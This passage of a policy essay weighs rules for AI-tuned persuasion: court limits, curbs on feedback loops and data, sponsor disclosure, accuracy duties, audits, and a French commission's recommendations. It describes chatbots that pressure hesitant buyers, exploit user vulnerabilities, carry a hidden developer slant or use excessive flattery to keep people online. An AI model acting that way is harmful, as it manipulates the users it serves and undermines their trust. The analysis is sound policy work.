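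The Supreme Court has left room for rules on automated tuning. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as expression, but a footnote reserved judgement on feeds that respond solely to how users behave. A system that shows people whatever kept others watching arguably expresses no view, and the same could be said of a reward model that picks the highest-scoring reply. But that reply may still be an argument about immigration, which a court would recognise as political speech however it was selected.

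Courts are more likely to uphold rules about the manner of speech than rules about its content. An American law from 1991 restricts unwanted calls that use an artificial or recorded voice, and the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in 2024 that this includes AI voices. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the law's exception for calls about government debts but left the general restriction in place. A law on automated persuasion would be more likely to be upheld if it applied equally to all subjects and sides.

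### What a rule could act on

Each proposal acts on some part of the tuning formula: the possible content (X), the objective (J) or what the tuner knows about the audience (A). A rule can stop the tuner from learning more about the audience during a conversation, limit the data used for tuning, or exclude false or very long replies from X. It can also require the tuner to disclose who chose J, or let an outsider inspect the whole process. Songs, adverts and chatbots show where each approach works and where it fails.

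| Rule acts on | Would catch | Would miss | Would wrongly forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Shop music that follows a customer's mood to keep her buying; a sales chatbot that adds pressure when she hesitates | A jingle or advert tuned beforehand on other people | A chatbot that answers a believer's reasons for a conspiracy theory |
| Data | Adverts aimed at teenagers whom software has judged to be stressed; a chatbot that uses secrets to sell | A jingle or campaign chatbot tuned on paid volunteers | A music service that learns what a subscriber likes |
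| Speaker | An unsigned campaign advert; an assistant with a hidden sponsor | A jingle that names its product; an openly partisan chatbot | An anonymous protest song |
| Claims | An advert or chatbot that invents figures | A catchy tune; true facts chosen to mislead | A satirical song; an honest claim that experts dispute |
| Speed and length | A chatbot that buries people in claims | Jingles, most adverts and short lies | A long answer that the user wanted |
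| Developer | A widely used assistant with a hidden slant | An open model that a consultancy has tuned; most song and advert generators | A health chatbot that is persuasive because it explains well |

### Breaking the loop

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg compares a persuasive chatbot to a control system such as a thermostat, since both adjust in response to feedback. He proposes barring systems from adapting to a person's reactions in order to persuade them.

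This targets what is new about conversational AI, and a regulator wouldn't have to judge the message. But it would remove only part of the effect. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o changed opinions about two thirds as much as a conversation did. A company could also tune its content on thousands of earlier listeners and then show it unchanged to a new one, which is roughly how Meta's advert writer works.

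The rule's worst fault is that it restricts adapting to people, which is often the honest thing to do. Costello's chatbot worked by answering the reasons people gave, and ignoring people's objections is hardly more respectful than listening to them. A narrower rule could let a system respond to what people choose to say, but not to signals they don't mean to send, such as a tremor in the voice or a long pause before typing. It would restrict the mood-following music but not the debunking chatbot. It would also exempt nearly every text chatbot that researchers have tested, since those responded to what people wrote.

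### Limiting the data

The law professor Martin Skladany has proposed "datarails", which would limit data instead of finished content. This is attractive because officials would not have to decide whether a song or an argument is manipulative, but much depends on which data the limits cover.

Privacy law is usually meant to protect personal details, and Belli thinks chatbots put them at greater risk. A social network had to infer from someone's clicks that they might own a dog, whereas people tell chatbots their medical history. Protecting this information is worthwhile for its own sake, but it would do little against political chatbots, because personal information made them less than half a point more persuasive in the 2025 experiments.

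Without records of how other people responded, developers could not build reward models for adverts, music or political replies. Limiting the use of these records would therefore restrict tuning directly, but it would also stop a developer from learning which explanations of a medicine patients understand. A compromise would forbid using the data for some objectives and allow it for others. In the United States, that would conflict with *Sorrell*, in which Vermont's law failed because it restricted data for marketing while permitting many other uses. A privacy law that applied to all purposes would be safer in court, but it would restrict beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

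### Naming the speaker

Labelling a chatbot as an AI seems to do little to make it less persuasive, though companies may still have a duty of honesty to label it.

Naming the sponsor helps listeners judge how far to trust a message, such as a mortgage recommendation that a bank paid for. The Supreme Court has been fairly receptive to such rules. In *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that freed companies to spend money on elections, it upheld by eight votes to one a requirement that political adverts name their sponsors. But it also protected anonymity in a 1995 case about a woman in Ohio who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A sponsor rule for automated systems could avoid most of that conflict by applying only to paid persuasion above a certain level of spending.

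Disclosing sponsors doesn't help against bias that no sponsor paid for. For example, a developer might train its assistant to favour politicians who oppose AI regulation, and the only name to disclose would be the developer's.

### Making claims accurate

An accuracy duty sounds simple until one counts the claims. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being accurate, independently of the others, and a conversation contains 37 of them, the average for the chatbots in the debating study. The chance that at least one is wrong is

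1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 0.85

A law that punished any false claim would penalise 85% of a quite careful chatbot's conversations. The law could more sensibly set a maximum error rate, or require developers to show the source of each factual claim and test whether their systems become less accurate when told to persuade. The conspiracy experiment suggests that telling a system to stick to accurate information is easy and greatly reduces errors.

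Someone still has to decide what is accurate. This is easy for the moon landings or a quoted council tax rate, but hard for the effect of a minimum wage on jobs, where a regulator would have to choose between economists who disagree. A duty that covered only checkable facts, such as dates, quotations and published statistics, would give officials less power over opinion, but it would still let a persuader mislead with well-chosen true facts, as newspapers can. Most songs make no claims to check, and advertising law already covers false statements about products.

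### Slowing the machine down

A law could limit the length and speed of replies from chatbots that argue about politics, since such limits removed the chatbots' lead over coached debaters. Compliance would be easy to check, and the law would treat all opinions alike. But it would still allow millions of conversations with chatbots as persuasive as a coached debater.

A word limit for chatbots would also keep full answers from people who want them. It would look much like restricting some people's speech to give others' more weight, an idea the Supreme Court rejected in a 1976 case about campaign spending. Making short replies the default would do less damage. The chatbot would say more only when the user asked, which would also leave people room to argue back.

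### Testing and suing the developer

Belli argues for outside audits because companies that give researchers access voluntarily can withdraw it when the findings become awkward. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring what spread on its platforms. Belli prefers the European model for food, where the law defines "safe" and national authorities take samples.

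Sampling conversations is harder than sampling sausages. If a share s of conversations is manipulative, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 2% of users were manipulated, as in some simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, an auditor who read five users' conversations would have about a 10% chance of finding a case, and would need to read about 150 for a 95% chance. If the share were one in 10,000, the auditor would need to read about 30,000. In either case, the auditor would have to recognise manipulation on reading it, and would be reading strangers' private conversations. Searching for vulnerable users first would be more efficient but even more intrusive.

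Testing models before release avoids the privacy problem. A score for persuasiveness alone would be a bad measure, because a model that talks people out of conspiracy theories would score as high as one that talks people into them. Testers could instead measure how far a model can move volunteers towards clearly false claims, and debrief them afterwards. In the United States, a requirement to test would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a requirement to get official approval, because courts are especially hostile to laws that require permission to publish.

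Liability applies only after harm has occurred. It suits a person who lost savings on a secretly sponsored tip, and Judge Conway's ruling shows that American claimants can get past the first stage of a lawsuit by treating a chatbot as a defective product. But liability does not help voters, who have no loss they can quantify. Auditing the large developers would also miss the consultancy with its downloaded model, so any rule meant for campaign chatbots would have to apply to whoever runs them.

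### France's eighteen recommendations

France's AI and Digital Council (CIANum) has combined several of these approaches. At the government's request, it set up a commission of nine experts, led by two psychiatrists and an AI researcher, which held 55 hearings and delivered its report to President Macron on 10 November 2026. In its summary, *Protéger sans empêcher* ("Protecting without preventing"), the council reports that 16% of people in France used generative AI to refine their vote in the last municipal elections, and warns of an "economy of cognition" in which companies make money, directly or indirectly, from human thinking. A chapter of the full report describes current law as a partial and ill-suited response to these vulnerabilities.

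The commission does not think that users or those around them should carry the burden of protection. This fits the evidence that warnings and AI labels do little. Its recommendations, as KultureGeek's *Une commission veut encadrer les chatbots IA en France* describes them, mostly concern the companies:

- Independent evaluators would test chatbots before release and regularly afterwards, and companies would have to show that their models don't exploit users' vulnerabilities.
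- Authorities and accredited researchers would get better access to data on training, use and monetisation.
- Disguised advertising in answers would be illegal, and companies would have to label commercially influenced content.
- Users could see what a chatbot has inferred about their health, politics or finances, contest it, and refuse its commercial use.
- Excessive flattery, simulated emotions and the impression of an exclusive relationship would be off by default.

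The last of these is the most original, and it deals with a form of influence that disclosure doesn't address. Raphaël Gaillard, one of the psychiatrists, told AFP, in *IA générative : des experts appellent Macron à mieux protéger les utilisateurs* (2026), that such a system is always available and has no intention other than to keep people online. That is too sweeping, since many people use these systems for practical tasks such as fixing spreadsheets. But there is a commercial reason for a common rule, because users like flattery, at least at first, and a company that removed it alone might lose customers to one that didn't. Belli recalls that OpenAI temporarily brought back a retired model in 2025 after some users felt betrayed by a less flattering successor.

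A default also leaves adults free to turn on simulated feelings if they want a companion that has them. The CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, an interview with Serena Villata, the AI researcher who co-chaired the commission, goes further. Its summary says the report argues for removing all emotional bias from these systems. That could make a chatbot worse at comforting someone. "Excessive" flattery will also be nearly as hard to define as manipulation.

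The commission proposes a code of conduct for candidates and parties before the 2027 presidential election, and wants the state to be able to detect AI-generated disinformation campaigns quickly. Detection would have officials making the kind of judgement that opponents of regulation fear, unless they looked only for fake accounts and did not assess opinions. Neither measure would stop a campaign chatbot that argued openly and accurately. KultureGeek notes that the recommendations would need changes in the law and coordination with the rest of Europe to become binding.

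According to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026), the commission's task was to protect people who use chatbots, AI companions and AI toys. Most of its recommendations would not cover a jingle tuned on listeners' choices or an advert written by a model trained on clicks.
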